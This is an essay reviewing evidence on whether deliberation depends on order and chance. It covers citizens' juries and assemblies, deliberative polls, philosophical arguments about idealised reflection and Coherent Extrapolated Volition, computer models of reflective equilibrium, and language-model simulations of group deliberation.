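Some British organisers have run two juries with the same design on a national question, so local circumstances matter less. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records for Research* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) describes two three-day juries with 17 members each. In the final vote, 33 of the 34 jurors supported the use of patient records for research. Of these, 24 wanted patients to be able to opt out, six wanted researchers to ask for consent first and three wanted no consent process.

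The two juries gave similar reasons, and both thought that access should depend on public benefit. But one was more strongly in favour of sharing records, while the other was more cautious and wanted patients to have more control. Their agreement on research is the easiest kind to reproduce, because almost any two juries will agree on a proposal that nearly everyone would support after hearing the evidence.

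In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report on two five-day juries of 18 people each. Jurors chose between AI systems that were more accurate and ones that could better explain their decisions. They generally preferred accuracy in medical cases, such as diagnosing strokes, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much. These results pool the votes of all 36 jurors, so they don't show how closely the two juries matched.

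Agreement between two runs of a deliberation is weak evidence that it would always end the same way. Suppose juries hearing a particular case would reach one verdict 80 per cent of the time and the opposite verdict 20 per cent. Two independent juries would still agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Ten juries would all agree only about 11 per cent of the time, so they would be much more likely to reveal the variation.

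*We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* describes such a series, which the research foundation Nesta ran between July and November 2025. Nesta randomly assigned 280 people to 36 workshops on the use of AI in public services, half of them online and half in person. All the workshops lasted three and a half hours and used the same materials, facilitation guide and core team of facilitators. Participants' attitudes became more positive by an average of 0.39 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and the change was similar in both formats.

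That result shows that the average of many workshops is stable when the format changes. Individual workshops may still have ended in different places, because differences between them could cancel out, as in the deliberative polls. Nesta allowed for differences between workshops in its statistical analysis but published only the averages. It would be useful to know how much the workshops differed beyond what differences between participants alone would produce. Because the design and the facilitators stayed the same and the assignment was random, these workshops could provide the baseline for chance that comparisons of mini-publics usually lack.

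### Three assemblies on electoral reform

The best-known apparent failure to repeat a result involves much longer deliberations. Between 2004 and 2007, British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands each asked an assembly of citizens chosen largely by lot to spend months studying how votes should be converted into seats. Each assembly recommended a different system.

| Assembly | Existing system | Recommendation |
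|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | Each district elects one member | Single transferable vote: voters rank candidates in districts that elect several members |
| Ontario, 2006–2007 | Each district elects one member | Mixed-member proportional: voters choose a local candidate and a party, and extra seats make the parties' totals more proportional |
| Netherlands, 2006 | Parties win seats in proportion to their national vote | Keep this system, but give voters more say over which of a party's candidates take its seats |

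The Dutch result can be explained without path dependence. The Netherlands already had one of the most proportional electoral systems in the world, so its assembly had no reason to solve the problem that concerned the Canadians. The two Canadian assemblies are a better test because they started from the same system and Ontario modelled its process on British Columbia's.

Both assemblies also rejected the existing system by large majorities and wanted seats to reflect votes more closely. But when members chose between the two main alternatives, British Columbia's preferred the single transferable vote by 123 to 31, and Ontario's preferred the mixed system by 75 to 25. Support for the single transferable vote was 80 per cent in one assembly and 25 per cent in the other. Chance in the selection of members can't by itself produce such a difference, because if both assemblies had been random samples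 of people with the same views, their results would usually have been within about 12 percentage points of each other.

Path dependence could turn a small initial difference into a large one. If a few respected members favour a system early, others may learn more about it and judge the alternatives by its strengths. Such a process would produce the lopsided votes, but they would also occur if each system suited its province better and most members recognised this.

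The assemblies' mandates gave them different reasons for choosing a system. British Columbia's members picked their own criteria for a good system, while Ontario's government gave its assembly a list of principles to consider. The mixed system also needs party seats in addition to local ones. Ontario's assembly proposed enlarging the legislature from 107 seats to 129 to make room for them. British Columbia's proposal kept the existing number of seats. A mixed system with that number would have required larger local districts, a serious drawback in a province with vast, thinly populated regions.

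The two assemblies were not independent either. Ontario's members could learn from British Columbia's experience, including the 2005 referendum, in which 57.7 per cent of voters supported the single transferable vote, short of the required 60 per cent. Different staff taught the two courses on electoral systems. The differences in mandate, geography and timing are enough to explain the opposite choices, so the comparison is only weak evidence of path dependence. Two assemblies in the same province, with the same mandate and no contact between them, would have been a much better test.

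## Does more time wash out the early differences?

Most experiments on order, facilitators and group membership last between a few minutes and a weekend, while a citizens' assembly can meet for months. With the extra time, people may eventually hear every argument, so that early accidents cancel out. *Deliberative Distortions?* describes the limiting case, Jürgen Habermas's "ideal speech situation", in which participants make and answer every argument and weigh them all without coercion. But people may instead take a position early and spend the remaining time defending it.

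### What washing out and hardening predict

Suppose many groups discuss a proposal for which there are five arguments in favour and five against, all equally strong. Every group raises all ten, in random order. A group's lean is the number of arguments it has accepted on one side minus the number on the other. If groups accept every argument they hear, they all end with a lean of zero. But suppose that once a group leans by two in either direction, it dismisses any further arguments for the other side. The spread between groups (the standard deviation of their leans) then develops very differently:

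| Arguments raised | Spread if groups accept every argument | Spread if groups dismiss opposing arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.0 |

Even when the early differences wash out, the spread between groups grows until the halfway point. A deliberation that ended then might look path dependent only because it was too short. If positions harden instead, the spread keeps growing, and 87 per cent of groups finish on one side or the other.

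Whether early differences wash out or harden, each group's opinion stops changing once the group has nothing new to consider, so watching one group until it settles can't show which happened. Finding out requires comparing several groups at several times.

### Four days on the Bloomfield Track

Most evidence on the stages of deliberation comes from single groups. One was a citizens' jury of 12 people that spent four days in January 2000 considering the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through World Heritage rainforest in Far North Queensland. They ranked five options, from covering the road with bitumen to closing it. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) lists each member's rankings. Before the jury met, two members ranked closure first and seven ranked it last. By the end, seven ranked it first and nobody ranked it last.

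As in the Scottish juries on wind farms, most of the change came before the formal discussion. The information phase lasted three times as long as the discussion, but Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, doubt that the extra time explains the difference, because the changes weren't proportional to the time spent. They emphasise "deliberation within", people's private weighing of reasons while they listen.

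This timing fits both hypotheses. By the time formal discussion began, the jurors may have heard most of the arguments that mattered, or they may have made up their minds.

On average, jurors came to disagree with two claims that campaigners had made: that erosion from the road was destroying coral reefs, and that the road gave remote communities important access. On a scale from −4 to 4, their average agreement fell from 1.4 to −0.8 for the reef claim and from 0.5 to −0.67 for the access claim. They came to see an existing inland route as another way to provide access, and worried less about the reef than about the development that a better road might bring to the rainforest. Niemeyer concludes in *Deliberation in the wilderness* that deliberation removed the distorting influence of the campaigns.

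This is good evidence that deliberation can undo influences people bring with them, but weaker evidence about influences that arise during the deliberation. Everyone on the jury heard the same witnesses in the same order. A second jury with a different programme might also have rejected the campaigners' claims but settled on another option.

### Agreeing on what matters

Niemeyer and Dryzek argue that good deliberation should produce meta-consensus, a broader version of List's meta-level agreement. People reach it when they accept the same values as legitimate, the same beliefs as credible and the same options as worth considering. Two jurors can agree that the rainforest and the local community matter, but still disagree about the road because they weigh them differently.

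To compare reasons with conclusions, the researchers asked each juror to sort 42 statements about the road from "most agree" to "most disagree". They calculated how closely each pair of jurors agreed on the statements and on the ranking of options. The average correlation for the statements rose only from 0.45 to 0.52, while the correlation for the options rose from 0.13 to 0.72. The jurors had shared many reasons from the start but drawn different conclusions from them.

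If most of the public already shares the relevant reasons, groups that begin with different arguments could reach similar conclusions once they have had time to consider all the reasons. But the groups must also give those reasons similar weight, which is less likely if the first reason they discuss affects how they see the others.

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to 19 forums. Their Deliberative Reason Index is high when any two participants agree about the options roughly as much as they agree about the considerations. The index rose in 16 of the forums, and the average participant's score rose by about 0.11 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1. In two control groups that answered the questions without deliberating, it fell by 0.12 in one and rose by 0.02 in the other.

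Niemeyer and colleagues expected longer forums to produce larger gains, but found no positive effect of duration. This is weak evidence about length, because 17 of the 19 forums lasted three or four days and none lasted longer. The largest effect came from participants working out their own rules for the discussion at the outset. Reasoning tended to improve more in forums that did this, especially on complex topics. The opening of a deliberation may therefore affect how well people reason for the rest of it, although most of the forums were not randomly assigned to different openings.

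Groups can reason well by this index and still reach different conclusions. One jury might agree that the rainforest matters most and vote unanimously to close the road, while another might agree that tourism matters most and vote unanimously to keep it open. Both could have perfect scores, because the index measures how well a group's conclusions fit its reasons, not whether another group would have found those reasons convincing.

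### What lasted after America in One Room

Fishkin and colleagues followed the participants in America in One Room for more than a year after their weekend in Dallas. They combined answers on the 26 most divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Of the 523 participants, 491 answered again ten months later.

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
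|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

About 30 per cent of the change on immigration remained, as did about 15 per cent of the change on foreign policy and the economy. Nearly all of the small change on health lasted. But when Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group, the long-term effects on policy opinions appeared to disappear.

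The changes of opinion that deliberation had produced faded over the next ten months, but participants had gone back to their usual friends and news sources during an election campaign. The fading is therefore not evidence that ten more months of deliberation would have moved them back towards their old opinions.

Other effects lasted longer. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They were no better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress immediately after the weekend, but they were better ten months later, which suggests that they had kept learning. Fishkin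 and colleagues assume that no unmeasured factor affected both engagement and voting. If their explanation is right, an early experience can keep influencing people's choices by changing what they pay attention to, even after their opinions on policy have moved back.

Even if every change of opinion had lasted, this would not have shown that the weekend could have ended only one way. Persistence shows that an endpoint is stable once people reach it, but several endpoints can be stable, as hardening predicts. Suppose one group decides to close a road and another, which heard first from shopkeepers, decides to keep it open. Each could hold its view for decades, and someone who followed only one group would find lasting agreement and no sign of the alternative.

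### What a model of an assembly has to reproduce

Researchers can rerun a simulated assembly as often as they like, but the results depend on how the simulated members change their minds. *Beyond the Echo Chamber* (Barrett, Gal and colleagues, 2025) lists four behaviours a realistic model should reproduce: members move closer to the experts' opinions, keep some variety of opinion, converge to a unique opinion and abandon extreme views. Variety and convergence are compatible if each member settles on their own opinion.

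Barrett and colleagues report that established models of opinion change fail at least one of these tests. One possible reason is that if everyone keeps moving towards everyone else's opinion, as in the averaging models of speaking order, the group ends in complete agreement and loses its variety. Another is that if people listen only to opinions close to their own, someone at the extreme may ignore both the experts and the other members, and never move.

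In their own model, each assembly member has a hidden level of open-mindedness. They fitted it to surveys from the Citizens' Assembly of Scotland, then varied the order and views of the expert speakers. The simulated assemblies still met all four criteria when the experts were chosen at random, held extreme views or alternated between opposite extremes. They also met them when up to 20 per cent of members were committed extremists.

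Barrett and colleagues conclude that assemblies with enough time and well-organised groups reach robust results whatever the order of experts. By "robust" they mean that the assemblies still meet the criteria, not that they reach the same conclusion. An assembly that settles around 0.3 on a scale of support and one that settles around 0.7 could both pass. The model also cannot provide independent evidence that opinions converge, because its designers required it to produce convergence.

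### An experiment that could decide

The New Haven deliberative poll, which randomised the order of two topics, lasted only a weekend. Citizens' assemblies average about 19 meeting days, but the best-known long ones, such as those on electoral reform, each ran once and followed one sequence. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated a deliberation of that length with the order randomised. Experiments on individuals can't show what happens over that much time either, because the philosophers who still showed order effects after reflection had spent only a minute or two on each case.

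A decisive experiment would need many groups, a long programme and an unfamiliar question, on which early influences are most likely to matter.

Suppose organisers randomly assign 1,200 people to 100 groups of 12. Fifty groups, chosen at random, spend two days on the case for a proposal and then two on the case against. The other fifty do the reverse. All the groups then continue for another 16 days with the same evidence and witnesses, and can return to any argument. Each facilitator runs groups of both kinds. No group votes before the last day, so that an early decision can't lock in a temporary difference.

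Participants would give their opinions privately at the start, after days 2, 4, 10 and 20, and six months later. Answering partway through could influence their final opinions, as it seemed to in the homeopathy experiments. Some randomly chosen groups should therefore answer only at the start, on the last day and six months later.

At each stage, researchers would compare the average opinions of the two sets of groups to measure the effect of order. They would also measure how far groups that followed the same order differed from one another, beyond what differences between individuals would produce, to estimate the effect of everything else that happened in the room. Both measures should shrink between day 4 and day 20 if early differences wash out, and hold steady or grow if positions harden. The gap between the two orders might also close while groups with the same order stayed far apart,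 which would mean that chance events in conversation matter more than the sequence of the evidence.

One hundred groups would be enough to detect fairly small effects. Suppose individual opinions within a group have a standard deviation of 1, and lasting influences on whole groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. The experiment would then detect a final gap of 0.2 between the two orders about 80% of the time. If it found no gap, it could rule out a lasting effect larger than about 0.14.

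The main obstacle is cost. The experiment would take 24,000 days of participants' time. At £85 a day, the average payment to the Scottish wind farm jurors, that comes to about £2 million before paying for staff or venues. Organisers who already run dozens of parallel workshops, as Nesta did, could randomise the order of evidence at almost no extra cost. That would measure how large the early differences are, but a workshop of a few hours is too short to show whether they disappear.

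## Would idealised reflection have one answer?

Even twenty days of deliberation would fall far short of idealised reflection. No experiment can give people full information and all the time they need, so the evidence on whether such reflection would lead to a single answer comes mostly from arguments and from simulations of very simple reasoners.

### What people would want if they knew everything

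Someone who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin may want to drink it, even though it would be bad for them. On a full-information theory, what is good for people is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt defended a form of utilitarianism that measures how well a life goes by how far it satisfies these informed desires. Peter Railton later refined the theory to ask what the informed self would want the actual person to want, because the two can need different things. A fully informed tourist, for example, would have no use for a map but would want their actual self to carry one.

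A related view, idealising subjectivism, holds that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. The philosopher David Enoch questioned this "because" in 2005, arguing that subjectivists owe an explanation of why they idealise at all. He compared reflection to a watch. People keep a watch's battery charged so that it shows the right time, but if the watch's reading determined what time it was, any reading would be right and the battery wouldn't matter. The comparison also shows why path dependence is a special problem for subjectivists. When two watches show different times, at least one is wrong, but if ideal reflection determines what is valuable, nothing outside it can decide between two conclusions.

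### Humanity's wishes, where they agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to all of humanity, as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had developed further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agree.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is really in box B. It is easy to predict that a better-informed Fred would ask for box B. Predicting what Fred would want after many years of learning is much harder, and Yudkowsky describes three difficulties:

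- Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred might come to want any of several things.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to Fred as he is now.

If a person's eventual wishes depended on what they happened to learn first, those wishes would be hard to predict, a problem Yudkowsky calls "spread". He proposes that the AI should need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent something. Suppose there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop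 safely rather than guess.

A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, so agreement would not mean a simple majority either. Before finishing the essay, Yudkowsky began to doubt that these rules belonged in the AI's initial instructions, because requiring broad agreement could make a flawed procedure hard to replace. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, still limits the AI to what most idealised people would want. For example, nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips, even if they disagreed about much else.

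The result could depend on whether people's wishes are combined before or after they are idealised. A comment on the forum post *CEV* suggests first finding what humanity's present wishes have in common, because wishes become harder to reconcile the further they are extrapolated. Suppose everyone wants to protect a forest, half for its timber and half for its wildlife. If the AI combines their wishes first, it has a shared goal to develop. If it idealises each person's wishes first, half may end up wanting a plantation and half a wilderness, which leaves little to combine.

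### Opinions after unlimited thought

Some social scientists make a similar assumption for a more modest purpose. *Deliberative Distortions?*, the study of group discussions in 21 deliberative polls, defines a person's "full-consideration attitude" as the opinion they would hold on an issue with unlimited information and reflection, and takes this to be the opinion that best fits their values and interests. The closer an actual opinion is to this ideal, the more "appropriate" it is. On a scale from 0 to 1, appropriateness is 1 minus the distance between the two.

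The researchers acknowledge that nobody ever knows what someone's full-consideration attitude is. They say they need only posit that it exists, but they also assume that each person has only one on each issue. Suppose a person who starts at 0.5 would end at 0.3 or 0.7 after unlimited reflection, depending on what they considered first. If a weekend of discussion moves them to 0.6, the appropriateness of their opinion falls from 0.8 to 0.7 measured against 0.3 but rises from 0.8 to 0.9 measured against 0.7, so nobody could say whether the weekend had distorted their opinion or improved it.

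A defender could reply that the person's values and interests decide which endpoint is right. That works if the person already has definite values and reflection only reveals what follows from them, but not if reflection also shapes those values. The study's measurements of how far groups moved don't depend on this question, but calling the movements distortions or improvements does.

### Can one person compare many lives?

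The early objections to full-information theories were about whether anyone could be fully informed. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. An adviser who compares life as a monk with life as a sailor has to know what each is like from the inside, and may be unable to learn some of this without living the life. The adviser could live the lives one after another and remember them all, or forget each one before starting the next.

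If the adviser remembers the first life while living the second, the order of the lives can affect the verdict. An adviser who has spent forty years at sea can't find out what a monastery is like for a monk who has never left it, because the adviser still remembers the sea. Reversing the order would instead distort the adviser's experience of the sailor's life. If the adviser forgets each life before living the other, neither affects the experience of the other, but the adviser may prefer the monastery as the monk and the sea as the sailor. Someone must then decide how to combine the two verdicts, and full knowledge of both lives doesn't provide a rule for that.

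In 1995 Connie Rosati published a related objection, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined insensitivity is also choosing which feelings to develop and which to suppress, whereas choosing peach ice cream over liquorice doesn't change a person's tastes. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so "chameleon-like" that no stable personality remained to prefer one of them. Rosati also doubted that people would have reason to care what such an adviser wanted for them.

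Norlin thinks Rosati showed that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. The objection also doesn't apply to theories based only on what people would want if they knew as much as they are capable of knowing. This standard is easier to meet but may make order more important, because people can't take in everything, and what they learn first may affect what they learn later.

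Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* defends the full-information theory by counting people's ideals, including their ideas about what kind of person to be, among their present motives. An adviser can then take those ideals into account. This helps someone whose ideals clearly favour one of two lives, but not someone drawn to both. Stephen Campbell argued in a 2006 thesis that a rough ranking of lives would be good enough, since people make rough comparisons all the time. A rough ranking could rule out miserable lives, but two advisers who had lived the better ones in different orders might still recommend different choices.

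### The same facts in a different order

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a more general form of the worry about order. Even an idealised person who eventually learns every fact, reads every book and has every relevant experience might end up with different values depending on what came first. The order of events often shapes people's values in ordinary life too. A person falls in love with someone who admires the Stoics, moves to another state with them, reads Seneca and makes friends whose political views are unfamiliar.

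A perfect Bayesian would reach the same factual beliefs whatever order the evidence came in, but Carlsmith is concerned with values, which facts may not settle. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn them into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. The altruist regards the book as brainwashing before reading it, but would regard it as an insight afterwards. Full information seems to require reading the book. If a second book would have protected the altruist's values, but only if read first, then two altruists who read the same books in different orders could end up disagreeing about how to live.

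This is an argument that path dependence is possible, not that it happens. Carlsmith suspects that people's reflection would be fairly sensitive to its starting point, but regards this as an empirical question. Reflection might also have no endpoint. A commenter in the 2013 discussion *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* notes that someone's moral conclusions might depend on the order of the arguments, or might never settle because the person keeps changing their mind when reviewing old arguments.

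### Choosing the ideal procedure

One response is to specify the best order or combine the results of many orders. But there are many ways to do either, and Carlsmith argues that choosing among them raises the same problem.

The facts alone don't seem to identify the best procedure. Someone has to decide, for instance, how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. In science, people can favour methods that have led to true answers before. A subjectivist has no independent truth about values to test a method against, and so no obvious reason to think that what works in physics will work in ethics.

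Letting people instead use whatever procedure they favour now may not produce one answer, because they may disagree about procedures too, and their preferences might depend on things like the weather or what they have read lately. Telling them to settle that disagreement by ideal reflection would be like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to choose one by voting under the best rule. Relying on people's current opinions about procedures also puts those opinions beyond criticism, even though someone who learned that their favourite procedure would make them abandon a friend might reasonably conclude that the procedure was bad.

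The remaining option is to use the procedure that the idealised person would approve of. This is circular, and many procedures could pass the test. Suppose one procedure turns people into egoists and another turns the same people into altruists. Each group may approve of the procedure that produced it, the egoists because it freed them from guilt and the altruists because it made them care about others.

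Idealised reflection may have no natural stopping point. If it is good for ten copies of a person to think about a question for a thousand years, it seems better for a hundred copies to think about it for a billion years. Where to stop wouldn't matter if the conclusion eventually stopped changing and other procedures led to the same one. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, but the definition of ideal reflection doesn't guarantee it.

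### Putting reflective equilibrium on a computer

Reflective equilibrium is a widely used method in moral philosophy. People start with their existing views, look for a few principles that would make sense of them, and adjust the views and the principles to each other until they fit (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025, *Reflective equilibrium*). The views can be about particular cases or at any other level of generality (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reflective Equilibrium*). John Rawls, who named the method, asked whether it would lead everyone to the same views but declined to speculate.

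Suppose someone believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that nobody may push a man in front of a trolley to save five people, and that a bystander may divert a trolley from five people towards one. The principle that it is wrong to kill one person to save five explains the first two beliefs but contradicts the third. The person can give up the third belief or look for another principle. Either response could lead to a consistent set of views.

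Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned this process into a computer model. An agent accepts or rejects sentences from a small set with fixed logical links between them, and has a theory made up of one or more of these sentences. The program scores each combination of views and theory as follows:

score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

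Account measures how well the theory's implications match the agent's current views. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot, and faithfulness is higher when the agent has kept more of their original views. The score combines these three measures using the weights a, s and f, which add up to 1. The agent picks the theory with the highest score given their views, then the views with the highest score given that theory, and repeats until neither changes.

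One example has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and contradicts 4. An agent who starts by accepting 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 can build a theory on sentence 1 and give up 6 and 7, or build one on sentence 2 and give up 3 and 4. The two results score equally well, and a random choice between tied options decides which one the agent reaches. If the agent starts by rejecting sentence 6, there is no tie, and the theory built on sentence 1 scores higher. A single initial opinion can therefore determine whether the process has one best endpoint or two.

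Beisbart and colleagues also ran the model from 500 random sets of starting views, and 95 per cent of the runs ended with the highest possible score. When they varied the weights instead, 88 per cent did. The step-by-step process therefore usually finds a best endpoint, but more than one endpoint could have the highest score.

Freivogel's *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023) used the same model to test uniqueness. The program generated 13,000 random sets of logical links between seven sentences and paired each with two random sets of starting views. Freivogel counted only the runs that reached a full equilibrium, which has the highest possible score and a theory that implies exactly what the agent believes.

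| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Same starting views: only one possible endpoint | 77% of 13,621 starting points |
| Different starting views, each with one endpoint: the endpoints are identical | 27% of 2,444 pairs |
| Different starting views: no contradiction between them at the start | 7% of pairs |
| Different starting views: no contradiction between them at the end | 31% of pairs |

Nearly a quarter of the starting points could lead to more than one equilibrium, even though the agent had the same views, logic and standards each time. Agents with different starting views usually ended up disagreeing, but they contradicted each other much less often than at the start.

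Freivogel then took 30 sets of links and tried all 2,186 possible starting positions in each. In a typical set, 870 of these positions led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different endpoints. Reflection thus eliminated most of the possible views. But in all 30 sets, every sentence accepted at one endpoint was rejected at another. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several incompatible positions, but not just any position.

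These percentages describe random logic puzzles, so we can't infer from them how often people would converge. Freivogel expects realistic problems to produce more ties, since one detailed application of the method involved more than a hundred elements. But people's moral views aren't random, and a shared upbringing or human nature might make their starting points more alike than those in the simulation.

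The model also leaves out the order effects that worry Carlsmith. Its agents consider all the sentences at once, so the only path dependence comes from random choices between tied options. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) instead model agents who meet cases one at a time. When a case conflicts with an agent's principle, the agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle or tolerate a looser fit between them. For example, someone who wants to maximise average well-being faces this choice when they hear an argument that eugenics would achieve it. Two people with the same principle and intuition could respond differently, and each response affects how they judge later cases.

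In these simulations, agents who reasoned alone tended to diverge. Giving them the same initial principles, intuitions and ways of handling conflicts limited the divergence but didn't always prevent it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made simplifying choices that favoured convergence, so they expect real people who reason alone to diverge at least as much. They suggest that when real communities agree, it is probably partly because their members influence one another. Agreement reached this way is weaker evidence of a single endpoint, because social influence can also lead different groups to agree on different things, as it did in the experiments on party politics.

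Both models depend on choices about how to reason. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the weights on account, systematicity and faithfulness should be the same for everyone, vary with the topic or be up to each person. If they are up to each person, Carlsmith's problem also applies to the choice of weights. Without either miscalculating, a person who cares more about simplicity may reach a different equilibrium from one who cares more about keeping their original beliefs.

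### Living with several endpoints

Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone concludes. On their view, if two people reach incompatible moral conclusions, at least one has made a mistake, just as when two people add up the same column of figures and get different totals. Realists may expect ideal reasoners to converge because they would all be responding to the same truth, but this requires ideal reflection to be good at finding the truth. If people start with mistaken intuitions, reflection might make their views consistent without making them correct. Lasting disagreement among ideal reasoners would then be a reason to doubt the method, but it wouldn't show that there was no truth to find.

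Others accept that there may be several equally good endpoints. Freivogel takes this view of justification. If humanity could reach several self-consistent futures, each the best by its own standard, Yudkowsky doesn't mind which it reaches as long as life there is good. This is reasonable when all the endpoints look attractive to people now. It is less comforting when one endpoint requires giving up something people now regard as essential and another would preserve it.

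A more cautious approach is to act only on what all the endpoints share. Carlsmith observes that none of a person's plausible idealised selves would want to spend their resources on torturing cats or eating as many bricks as possible. Doing so would therefore be a mistake for that person, even if those selves disagreed about almost everything else. Yudkowsky's proposal applies the same idea to humanity, though it requires strong agreement rather than unanimity.

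How much this approach can settle depends on which endpoints count. In Freivogel's simulations, the endpoints reachable from all possible starting positions, taken together, had no common ground, because every sentence was accepted at one endpoint and rejected at another. The endpoints reachable from any single starting position varied much less, and contradicted each other on every sentence in only 8 of 30,879 cases. People may therefore learn more from the common ground among their own possible endpoints than from that among everyone's. Even then, many practical questions could remain open, and doing nothing about them also has consequences.

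The AI researcher Paul Christiano is willing to trust a series of small steps in which the people at each step endorse the next. People who are busy fending off disasters or fighting each other could hand their hard questions to versions of themselves who are safe and at peace, and so better placed to decide how to continue. This avoids having to define perfect reflection in advance, and a person can have good reason to trust the first step without knowing where the last will lead.

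This approach doesn't make the endpoint unique, though. If each of ten steps offered two directions that a person would endorse, there could be up to 1,024 endpoints. A person might also approve of every step as they reached it but be horrified by the final result if they could see it at the start. Christiano recognises some of these limits. The approach is most useful for fixing obvious problems, and the hard questions about values remain afterwards. Even simple improvements can change the balance between someone's conflicting desires.

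Carlsmith himself stops expecting idealised selves to provide the final answer. They can still be valuable advisers, especially when wise and well informed, but the person has to decide which to trust and how far. On this view, deciding what to value is partly an act of creation. That makes it easier to accept several endpoints, but it means giving up the subjectivist's hope that facts about the person already fix the right answer.

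### What experiments on people can show

Idealisation might remove the causes of the order effects seen in experiments, so those effects don't refute the idea of a single ideal endpoint. Someone with a perfect memory wouldn't favour the second side in a trial just because they had heard it more recently. Someone who knew where every opinion came from wouldn't count the first speaker's evidence four times. With unlimited time, the philosophers who judged the trolley cases could have gone through them in every order and looked for a judgment that fitted them all.

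Other order effects are harder to dismiss as mistakes, such as when a resident weighs road safety against lost trade differently depending on which comes up first. More time would lead to a single answer only if the resident would reach the same balance between safety and trade from either starting point.

Realists can say that one of the resident's two possible weightings is closer to the truth. Subjectivists can call a weighting mistaken only if the resident's idealised self would reject it, but the resident may have one idealised self who rejects it and another who doesn't. Subjectivists would be arguing in a circle if they defined ideal reflection as reflection without errors and then used it to identify the errors.

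The absence of an order effect wouldn't show that reflection has a single endpoint either. Both halves of the New Haven poll came to favour the same policy on tax revenue, but they had read the same briefing, chosen from the same short list of options and talked for only a weekend. People can agree on the first ten steps of an argument and disagree about the eleventh, so longer reflection gives them more chances to diverge as well as to correct mistakes. It's also possible that large differences remaining after a weekend would disappear after a century of reflection.

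Experiments can still test whether a particular order effect is an error by people's own standards. Researchers could give the same cases to two groups in opposite orders, show each person how the other group judged them, explain why the groups differed and ask everyone to reconsider. If the groups then agreed, and still agreed months later, better reflection would seem to remove the original difference. If most people understood the explanation but stood by the judgment their order had produced, it would be much harder to assume that their idealised selves would agree. A general warning probably isn't a strong enough test, since wording affected the philosophers in the 2015 trolley study even though they knew about its effects.

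## What does the person who simulates a deliberation decide?

Anyone who wanted to act on the results of idealised reflection would have to simulate it. The simulator is the person or system that sets up and runs a model of other people's deliberation. Researchers already do this on a small scale with language models. They give each copy of a model a persona with attributes such as an age, a job and a political party, let the copies discuss a question, and record their final views.

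### Choices that every simulation requires

Organisers of real mini-publics face many of the same choices, but cost, custom and the participants settle some of them. Someone who simulates a deliberation has to make every choice, because the program needs a rule for each.

| Choice | Possible settings | Why it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A random sample, or equal numbers from each side | Small groups can start with different majorities |
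| Who speaks first | A fixed order, a random order or volunteers | Later speakers may adjust to the first |
| What the group settles first | Criteria before options, or the reverse | Early answers can rule out later ones |
| How the chair behaves | Keeping time, summarising or challenging agreement | A summary can draw attention to one proposal |
| When it stops | After a set number of rounds, or at unanimity | Opinions may still be changing |
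| How to combine the results | An average, a majority vote or unanimity | The same opinions can produce different decisions |

*AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026) presents a program in which language-model agents plan a trip together. Its users have to choose one of several rules for who speaks next and one of five voting rules. Suppose three travellers each rate the current plan 6 out of 10, and rate a new plan 10, 10 and 3. Under "most pleasure", the new plan wins by 23 points to 18. Under "least misery", which compares the lowest scores, the current plan wins by 6 to 3.

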